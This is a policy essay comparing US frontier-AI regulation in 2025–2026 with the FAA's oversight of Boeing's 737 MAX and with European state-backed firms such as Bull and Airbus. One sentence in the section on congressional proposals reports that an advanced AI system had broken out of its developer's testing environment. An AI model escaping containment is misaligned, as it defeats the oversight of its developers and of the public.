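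House Republicans then passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. On July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because supporters such as Senator Ted Cruz voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, too few Republicans saw the race with China as a reason to override their own states.

Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the plan's stated aims included removing "red tape and onerous regulation". The plan also called for a review of investigations and orders by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, to find any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

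Republicans tried again in November to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to put the measure in the annual defence bill but dropped it. In December, Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withholding some federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration still needed judges or Congress to agree.

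### How Mythos changed the White House's approach

Bullock says the administration's statements changed markedly after April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved unusually good at finding flaws in software. Officials who had dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks began to talk about balancing innovation and safety. They even considered requiring a licence before a model's release, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines.

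The order Trump signed on June 2 was much milder. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump said America leads partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order created a voluntary programme in which the National Security Agency evaluates new models. According to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, officials would use a secret benchmark to decide which models counted as frontier.

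Ten days later, in a far stricter move, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company had to disable them for everyone (Kahn, 2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

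The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Bullock calls the episode a de facto licensing regime. He objects that the government improvised it with powers Congress had not designed for AI and gave the company no due process.

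The June order is strong evidence that Washington can restrain a strategically important developer. Officials took a leading company's newest models off the market for more than two weeks without a new law. However, this was a short emergency measure against a company already in a legal dispute with the administration over its supply chain designations, so it is weaker evidence of how officials would treat a company they liked.

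### The proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. It would require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Roll Call reports that the draft defines these as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers would also have to report serious incidents and hire independent auditors. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would license the auditors and receive $100 million a year.

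In return, the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that supports state AI laws, objected that the draft would turn the current minimum standard into a maximum.

Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework published at the time but would not pass it unchanged. The audits might achieve little, because the draft does not clearly require a developer to fix the problems an auditor finds. The preemption could also block more state laws than its sponsors intend. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses in a way that only the federal government could. Courts might similarly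 strike down a state rule on chatbots if companies could obey it only by changing how they train their models. The draft would also stop states from responding to new dangers in 2027, 2028 and much of 2029, when models will be more capable.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft. The draft's sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on July 23. Meanwhile, Senate leaders were negotiating a bill that would go further by giving developers a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable precautions. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that under the bill the government could block unsafe models and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

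| Proposal | What it would require | Effect on state laws | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Published safety plans, incident reports and independent audits | Blocks laws on AI development for three years | Published for comment in June |
| FRONTIER Act | Similar duties, depending on the developer's size | Sets a single national standard for transparency, audits and reporting on catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House in July |
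| Senate draft | Design to prevent catastrophic risks, with a federal power to block models | Blocks enforcement of state laws on certain risks | Talks at a standstill by late September |

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act accepted that the United States is in a race with China but denied that safety rules would make it lose. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the Republican Erin Houchin said that innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". She pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

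The Senate talks stalled over more ordinary matters. The main dispute was over who should run the safety tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do it. Time was also short. Cruz, who chairs the committee, said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that committee work on the bill would have to wait until after the November elections.

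### The task force and the midterm elections

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to keep the United States ahead in AI. Its leaders include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the FTC's chairman (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Trump did not say what powers the force would have, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026).

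Trump's remarks in November did not rule out all regulation. Early in the month he said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The two statements are compatible if he would accept light rules and reject demanding ones, but he has not said which rules he would consider too demanding.

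Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, starting in January 2027. Smith (2026) suggests in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

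A narrow law on testing for biological, nuclear and cyber risks therefore looks more likely than a broad one. Republicans would probably want preemption in return, and Democrats now have less reason to concede it than Trahan had in June.

### Forbearance, or no law to enforce?

Regulatory forbearance is clearest when a government stops using a power it still has. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report large training runs and safety test results. The act was still in force, so the government could have kept requiring those reports.

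In a smaller example, the FTC cited the Action Plan in December 2025 when it set aside an order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Rytr is not a frontier developer, and the FTC's chairman had opposed the order when the agency adopted it in 2024. The agency had not stopped scrutinising large AI companies, since in September 2025 it had demanded information from OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and xAI about their chatbots' effects on children.

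Most of the federal government's leniency consists of not legislating. Congress has not required developers to make frontier models safe, so agencies have no such duty to enforce. The absence of a law counts as forbearance only if officials would have wanted the law for a less important industry, which is hard to show for an administration that dislikes regulation in general. The attempts to override state laws are a separate case, because there the federal government is trying to stop other regulators from using their powers.

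The distinction affects how long developers can expect leniency to last. A new president could restore Biden's reporting requirement in a day, but a federal safety law would need to pass Congress. A three-year ban on state AI laws would stop states from acting even if the next president wanted them to.

### What else explains the lack of regulation?

Politicians invoked the race with China throughout 2025 and 2026, so that argument cannot explain why federal policy changed sharply after Mythos. Mythos gave officials a concrete danger to worry about, which seems to have mattered more than any new information about China.

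The administration's chip policy also suggests that the race with China isn't its main concern. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue, and he was still pointing to the government's share of such sales in September 2026, according to Stan. Officials argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. But if a few weeks of safety testing could make the United States lose its lead, selling China the chips it lacks is a much larger risk.

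General opposition to regulation explains much of the resistance to regulating AI developers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) justifies the December order by the cost of complying with different state laws, a cost companies would face even if China had no AI industry.

Lobbyists also use the race argument, as Facebook did in 2018, which makes lobbying harder to separate from it. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* cites a Forbes estimate that the lobbying fight over state AI laws involved $150 million. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have funded the campaign against those laws. But donors concerned about safety funded the other side, and in 2025 the industry failed to get Congress to preempt those laws, even with the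 president's support.

The race probably affects how demanding the rules are more than whether there are any. Trump's condition for accepting guardrails is about China, and even the FRONTIER Act's sponsors promised not to slow innovation. The race also gives politicians who oppose regulation for other reasons an argument that appeals to voters worried about national security. Developers do not always make that argument. In September 2026, leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

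### Security as a reason for stricter rules

Anyone who takes the race seriously should want some rules that developers might find inconvenient. The clearest case is for rules that protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has them can run the model. If Chinese spies stole the weights of the best American model, they could erase a seven-month lead in a day. On the assumptions used above, security that slowed research by 5% would take about 12 years to erase that lead. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would make developers explain how they protect unreleased weights. In June, Trump ordered security agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, as GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported.

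Testing has a similar justification, because a government that tests a model before release can learn whether it would help an enemy attack power stations or make a biological weapon, and can warn the likely targets. The Action Plan recommended government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, along with stronger enforcement of export controls on chips. It therefore used the race with China to support fewer rules in some areas and more in others.

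Security agencies may still be poor substitutes for a safety regulator. They care most about what foreign enemies could do with a model, and they want to use the best models themselves. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the June memo also called for faster military use of AI and for ending programmes in which a company had imposed unauthorised conditions. Such an agency might restrict who can buy a model but overlook a fault that would delay its own access. Secret tests also make this hard for outsiders to notice. The independent audits and public safety plans in the House bills would address part of this problem, as would protection for employees who report serious dangers. Bullock criticises the House draft for protecting employees who report a breach of federal law but not those who report a danger that is legal.

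## Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Aircraft makers have worked for decades under the kind of safety law that Congress has not passed for AI. No airliner can carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves its design. But the FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. In 2017 it approved Boeing's 737 MAX without understanding new software that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

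The FAA's reliance on Boeing for information explains more of that failure than Boeing's importance to the country does. Boeing's importance probably mattered more afterwards, when officials were deciding how to punish the company and how to keep it in business.

### Why the government needs Boeing

Boeing has been the only US maker of large airliners since it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. It is one of the country's largest exporters, and it builds tankers, fighters and helicopters for the armed forces. In March 2025 the Air Force chose Boeing to build its next fighter, the F-47.

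Airlines can buy from Airbus, Boeing's European rival, but Airbus has already sold most of the planes it can build for years ahead. A new American manufacturer would need many years and tens of billions of dollars to design an airliner and get it approved. But the government needs only Boeing's factories, engineers and designs, which could survive a bankruptcy that wiped out the shareholders, as General Motors' main business did in 2009 with government money.

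### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

A manufacturer has to show that a new design meets the FAA's standards. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, a company can appoint some of its own employees to check the evidence on the FAA's behalf. The FAA is then supposed to review the riskiest parts of their work before it issues a certificate.

The FAA has good reasons to delegate. The engineers who know most about a new system usually work for the company that designed it, and the FAA could not hire enough people to repeat all their work. Regulators in other countries delegate too. The FAA meant to hand over routine, well-understood items and keep new or safety-critical ones.

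*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of how this worked in practice. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it after an 18-month investigation. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the plane's approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. About 1,500 Boeing employees could act for the FAA, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff. Of those staff, 24 were engineers, or one for every 62 Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

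The designees depended on Boeing for their pay. The FAA used to appoint designees individually, and they dealt with the agency directly. Under a new system that took full effect in 2009, Boeing appointed them and its managers handled much of the communication with the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

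### What MCAS did, and what the FAA did not know

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the plane was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

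The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and again after the pilots corrected it. Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches, but first they had to work out what was happening, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from older 737s. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could order 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on that contract alone. According to the minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A designee agreed to a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition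 to an existing system.

The committee found that Boeing and its designees kept several facts from some or all of the FAA:

- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. At least four designees knew about the test.
- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Hours later it asked the FAA's training office to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The office agreed without knowing about the change.
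- In June 2016 a designee raised concerns about how MCAS would react to faulty sensor data. Boeing colleagues dismissed them.
- In August 2017 Boeing learned that a warning meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX planes. It kept delivering them, and told neither the FAA nor its customers until after the first crash.

Boeing was not solely to blame for the FAA's ignorance. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew about the 2016 change from taking part in the test flights, but they did not tell the other offices. The rules also did not require Boeing to report the simulator result. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in a 2021 audit that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

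### Between the two crashes

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA issued emergency instructions on what to do if the tail moved by itself, but they did not mention MCAS. The agency had deleted the name from a draft, later explaining that an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency.

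In December, FAA staff estimated that without a software fix the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

That decision looks less reckless given that the estimate covered decades of flying by a much larger fleet. If it assumed 5,000 planes flying for 30 years, it implied that a plane would crash about once in every 10,000 years of service. With about 300 planes in service, the chance of another crash in the next four and a half months would have been about 1%. Officials may therefore have believed they had time. But passengers did not know about the risk, and 1% was extraordinarily high for an industry in which accidents on US airlines had killed only one passenger between 2010 and 2018.

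On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the MAX the next day, the European Union on March 12 and Canada on March 13. The United States followed later that day. Until then, the FAA had maintained that it lacked the data to justify a grounding.

Foreign regulators had less to lose by grounding the plane because Boeing was not their manufacturer. Europe is home to Airbus, and China was developing its own airliner. Whatever their motives, their decisions left the FAA almost alone in letting the plane fly. The worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC Bay Area.

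### A stricter law and an exception

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It made the FAA approve individual designees, required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and set penalties for managers who pressured designees. In a statement from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), its chair, Peter DeFazio, called Boeing's ability to put a "fatally-flawed aircraft" into service an indictment of the certification process.

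The FAA was slow to improve, and it still had too few engineering resources when the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) reported in February 2021, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Gates's *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (2021) quotes the auditors' conclusion that "much work remains". The OIG lists two of its 14 recommendations as still open. One is to update the rule on adding new technology to old designs, as Boeing did with MCAS.

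The 2020 law also required any plane approved after December 2022 to have a modern crew-alerting system, which shows pilots what has failed and what to deal with first. The 737 is Boeing's only airliner without one, because the FAA had accepted the company's argument that installing it on the MAX would be impractical and expensive. When two new versions of the MAX were about to miss the deadline, Congress exempted them.

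As a condition of the exemption, Boeing had to provide safety improvements for the whole MAX fleet, including another source of data on the plane's angle to the air. The FAA approved the MAX 10 in October 2026, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it, according to Associated Press' *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). That approval triggered the fleet-wide requirements, as Ryan reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026). The exemption was regulatory forbearance, but passengers may have gained from it because the improvements reach planes that the original deadline did not cover.

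### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. The department promised to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions, an arrangement called a deferred prosecution agreement that it had also used with the bank HSBC. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the families of crash victims.

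The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, about what prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine that only cancels the gain is a poor deterrent, because a company can expect to escape detection some of the time. The grounding was a much harsher punishment, costing Boeing an estimated $20 billion.

On January 5, 2024, two days before the 2021 agreement was due to expire, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. In May, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud.

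Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because of how the government planned to choose an independent monitor. In May 2025 the department settled for a non-prosecution agreement, which let Boeing avoid a guilty plea and hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor. Boeing committed $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for its own safety and compliance work. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to protect the flying public, but concluded that he could not refuse the government's request merely because he disagreed with it.

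Boeing's strategic importance may have helped it avoid a criminal conviction. Agencies can bar convicted companies from federal contracts, and Justice Department guidelines tell prosecutors to consider how a conviction would harm employees and the public. But agencies can grant exceptions to the bar, and in 2024 prosecutors were willing to see Boeing convicted despite its defence work. They also had a reason to avoid a trial regardless of Boeing's importance, because in 2022 a jury had acquitted its former chief technical pilot, the only individual they charged.

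### Limits on production

After the door-plug failure, the FAA stopped Boeing from building more than 38 MAX planes a month. The limit was a useful way to restrain a company the country could not do without, because it threatened Boeing's revenue but let airlines keep receiving planes. It cost Boeing little at first, since quality problems and then a strike kept output below 38 a month.

The FAA had also taken back the job of certifying each finished plane as airworthy, which is separate from approving its design. It did so for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued the certificates in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could issue them all again because the two groups had similar findings, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). By then the monthly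 limit had risen to 47.

Comparing results was a better basis for restoring trust than a promise from Boeing would have been, although Boeing's staff knew about the comparison and may have been unusually careful. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said inspectors could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production. The decision also suited Boeing's plans to build more planes (Shepardson, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*, 2026). The FAA has kept some control over the pace of production, and in November 2026 Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver planes from a new 737 line (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026).

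The FAA's fines have been much weaker than its limits on production. In September 2025 it proposed a $3.1 million penalty, equal to 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue, for hundreds of violations around the time of the door-plug failure. Among other things, the FAA alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a designee to sign off a plane so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the designee had found that it did not meet the standards. Congress had set penalties for such pressure about three years before the alleged incident. The FAA began returning certification work to Boeing in the same month it proposed the fine.

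### How Boeing raised money in 2020

When the pandemic stopped most air travel in March 2020, the MAX was still grounded and Boeing was running short of cash. It asked the government for at least $60 billion for the aerospace industry. Congress set aside $17 billion for loans to companies critical to national security, and many people assumed Boeing would borrow much of it.

The Treasury had to take shares, or rights to buy shares, in any listed company that took one of the loans. Borrowers also had to suspend dividends and share buybacks and limit job cuts. Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, said the company would look for funding elsewhere if the government insisted on a stake. The Treasury lent only about $736 million of the $17 billion. Nearly all of it went to the trucking company YRC, and the government took almost 30% of YRC's shares in return.

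On March 23 the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds, and investors became willing to lend again. On April 30 Boeing sold $25 billion of bonds and said it did not plan to seek government aid. Its shareholders therefore benefited from public support without giving the public a stake or accepting the Treasury's conditions. The Pentagon also helped by paying large contractors more of their money before they finished the work.

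However, lenders did not treat Boeing's debt as if the government had guaranteed it. Boeing paid about 4.5 percentage points more on its ten-year bonds than the Treasury did. With that difference, the extra interest on $25 billion would be about $1.1 billion a year. The Federal Reserve's announcement probably helped mainly by reviving the market for all large companies' bonds. A similar programme for AI debt would let officials deny that they were rescuing any particular company.

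Boeing entered the crisis with less cash than it could have had because it had spent more than $43 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019. Expecting government help may have made this seem safer to Boeing. But companies with no strategic importance bought back shares on a similar scale, so the buybacks are weak evidence of moral hazard. When Boeing ran short of cash again in 2024, it sold about $24 billion of shares and convertible securities to protect its credit rating, so its existing shareholders bore the cost through dilution.

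### Why did the FAA fail?

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed regulatory capture. FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56% of respondents thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, though only a quarter of the wider safety organisation replied. According to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing inappropriately influenced a simulator test of pilots' reaction times even while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

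Most of this evidence concerns Boeing's costs and schedules, and it does not show that officials were lenient with the company for the sake of exports or defence. Four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018, so delegation was not a special favour to Boeing. But an international panel of regulators found that the FAA had let Boeing itself accept about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX, which did not appear to be common practice elsewhere.

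A shortage of staff and expertise at the FAA explains more of its original mistake in approving the 737 MAX than favouritism towards Boeing does. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to turning up at a knife fight "with Nerf weapons". European and Canadian regulators had no reason to favour Boeing, yet they also accepted the MAX before the crashes, relying heavily on the FAA's work. More FAA engineers might have asked better questions, but they would still have needed Boeing to share its test results.

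Congress made the problem worse. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on complaints about certification, and the FAA set up a committee that led to wider delegation. A Boeing employee and Ali Bahrami, an FAA manager, chaired the committee. Bahrami then worked for the aerospace industry's trade association before returning in 2017 as the FAA's head of safety. Congress passed another law promoting delegation in October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash. However, the FAA had created the current system in 2005, so Congress was encouraging a policy that the agency already favoured.

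Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for the FAA's actions after the first crash, because by then it had an estimate of the danger and knew that Boeing had not fully tested MCAS. Bahrami told investigators that what the FAA learned after Lion Air had not raised serious red flags for him, because the design relied on pilots to intervene. Deference to Boeing is a more plausible explanation at this stage, although overconfidence in pilots could have led to the same decision.

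### What carries over to AI developers

Like Boeing, AI developers know more about their products than the government does, do most of the testing themselves, and have rivals who may release first. Boeing's designees show that giving employees a public duty does not make them independent. The outside auditors in the Obernolte–Trahan draft would be an improvement, but developers would still choose and pay them, so an auditor could lose business by being strict.

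A developer could also follow every testing rule and still leave out its most worrying result, as Boeing did with the 10-second simulator test. Requiring developers to report any result that casts doubt on a safety claim would help, provided employees could go directly to the regulator. Regulators should also decide for themselves when a product is new enough to need a full review. Boeing avoided scrutiny by presenting MCAS as an addition to an old system, and a developer could similarly present a much more capable model as a minor update.

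The FAA has powers that no AI regulator in the United States has. It must approve an aircraft's design before anyone can sell the aircraft, and it can ground a fleet or limit production. The Commerce Department had to rely on export controls when it acted against Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Aviation regulators abroad can also ground a plane when the FAA hesitates. AI has no comparable network of national regulators that routinely accept, and sometimes reject, one another's approvals.

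Accidents are also easier to investigate in aviation. Flight recorders helped investigators connect two similar crashes to the same software, while people might never learn that an AI model had helped a criminal plan an attack. Regulators also have more time to study a plane than an AI model. Boeing spent more than five years developing the MAX, and airlines will fly it for decades, whereas leading AI developers can release several models in a year.

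In other ways, AI developers should be easier to restrain. An airline that loses its MAX planes may wait years for replacements, but many customers can switch to another company's AI model within days. A government can therefore suspend one developer's model with less disruption to the public, provided rivals' models do not share the fault. It can also restrict a model to some customers, as officials did when they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Like the production cap on the MAX, such a restriction limits the harm without cutting off the users who need the product most.

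## European national champions in computers, aircraft and batteries

Boeing was already a successful company when the US government came to depend on it. European governments have often tried to create such companies to avoid relying on foreign suppliers. These are *national champions*, companies that a government favours because it sees their success as a national interest.

France kept the computer maker Bull in business for decades without making it competitive. Airbus began as a subsidised newcomer and now delivers more airliners than Boeing. Sweden let the battery maker Northvolt go bankrupt in 2025. All three could claim strategic importance, so strategic importance alone cannot explain their different outcomes. Airbus probably did better than Bull because it had to win customers abroad. Governments could let Northvolt fail because they had put in limited sums and another company could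 take over its factories.

### Plan Calcul and the rescues of Bull

In 1964 the American company General Electric bought control of Bull, then France's leading computer maker. Around the same time, the United States refused to let France's atomic energy commission import powerful computers it wanted for work on the hydrogen bomb. President Charles de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry. According to Bull's company history, the plan was meant to meet defence needs and make France technologically independent of the United States.

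The plan's main creation was the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), formed by merging two smaller French computer makers. The government left Bull out because it had an American owner, so CII started without the French company that knew most about selling computers to businesses. In 1967 CII and the state signed an agreement on which machines the company would develop with public money.

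*Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, finds that the government became CII's funder, entrepreneur and client, although it had set out to avoid this. A company in that position can do everything officials ask and still learn little about what other customers want. Public bodies bought many of CII's computers, but not enough. IBM could spread the cost of designing a new model over customers around the world, while CII had to recover its costs mostly in France.

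An alliance with other European companies might have solved that problem. In 1973 CII joined Siemens of West Germany and Philips of the Netherlands in Unidata, which planned to sell a common range of computers. Two years later the French government decided to merge CII with Honeywell Bull instead, and Unidata collapsed. Honeywell, another American company, had taken over General Electric's computer business. Time magazine reported that France had abandoned the "chimera" of a home-grown rival to IBM after nearly nine years.

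France nationalised Bull in 1982, and the rescues grew larger. In *Question écrite n° 7003*, a 1993 written exchange in the Assemblée nationale, the government told an MP that Bull had lost 15 billion francs in three years. The state and its telephone company, France Télécom, had put 13.5 billion francs of capital into Bull between nationalisation and the end of 1992. The government promised to contribute "one last time" before privatising it. European Commission records show another 11.1 billion francs in 1993 and 1994.

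Together these payments total 24.6 billion francs, or about €3.75 billion without adjusting for inflation. This total excludes research grants and the benefit of government orders. The MP cited a figure of 42 billion francs from a book by a former chairman of Bull. The government replied that this figure covered several companies and mixed capital with research aid.

Bull had what Kornai called a soft budget constraint. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 10796*, the government described the company as too dependent on the state and said it wanted to end the recurring injections of capital. There is some evidence that this dependence affected Bull's risk-taking. While state-owned, it bought the American computer maker Zenith Data Systems, which became a major source of its losses. But IBM, which had no state owner, also lost billions of dollars in the early 1990s, so Bull's losses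 were partly due to a bad market.

France privatised Bull during the 1990s, then rescued it again with €450 million in loans in 2001 and 2002, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 1 December 2004 on the State aid* (2005). Bull was supposed to repay the money by June 2003 but did not. France then offered €517 million of new aid, equal to the old loan plus interest. In return, Bull would pay the state 23.5% of its pre-tax profits for eight years. French officials valued those payments at €50–60 million, so about 90% of the new aid was a gift.

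The Commission polices state aid in the European Union and could have blocked the aid to Bull. Its "one time, last time" rule normally forbids a second round of restructuring aid within ten years unless exceptional events outside the company's control make it necessary. That period had not quite passed. The Commission approved the aid because of the scale of the internet crash, although in the same decision it blamed Bull's difficulties mainly on poor choices of technology and markets. It had some reasons to be lenient, since Bull held only about 3% of the European server market and its bondholders were giving up about 90% of their claims.

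The rescues did not save most of the jobs. Bull's workforce fell from 44,500 in 1990 to 9,500 at the end of 2001.

Bull's managers had defended the aid on strategic grounds. The Christian Science Monitor's *France Tries to Save Groupe Bull* quotes a vice president who argued in 1991 that information technologies were "the basis of all the economy". That was a good forecast, but it did not explain why France needed Bull to supply those technologies. In 2026 the French state bought Bull again, this time from the technology company Atos for €404 million, according to Techzine. The case for this purchase is stronger than the case for aid was in 1991, because Bull makes supercomputers and has hardly any European rivals.

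### Concorde and Airbus

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner. Their treaty had no exit clause, and when a new British government considered cancelling the project in 1964, it feared that France would take it to court. The estimated cost rose from less than £200 million to more than £1 billion. Foreign airlines gave up their options to buy the plane, leaving only two state-owned airlines, British Airways and Air France, which flew 14 Concordes between them.

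Airbus began a few years later with a more conventional plane, the A300, a twin-engine airliner for busy short and medium routes. The designers reduced its size after talking to airlines, and chose American engines that airlines already knew. Sales were still poor until 1977, when Airbus lent four planes to Eastern Air Lines in the United States for a six-month trial. Eastern then ordered 23. An American airline had no political reason to buy a European plane, so its order was much better evidence of quality than one from Air France.

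European governments paid for much of the development through *launch aid*, a loan that the manufacturer repays from sales. A government that lends €1 billion and collects €2 million for each plane sold gets its money back, without interest, after 500 sales. If the manufacturer sells only 250, the government loses half its money and the manufacturer owes nothing more. If the manufacturer sells 1,000 and the payments continue, the government doubles its money.

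Unlike a grant to cover losses, launch aid rewards a company for making planes that airlines want. It also creates moral hazard, and both effects appeared at Airbus. Britain got back more than the £250 million it lent for the A320, which became one of the best-selling airliners in history. Airbus sold only 251 A380s, and Germany had recovered about a third of its €942 million loan for that plane when Airbus announced in 2019 that it would end production.

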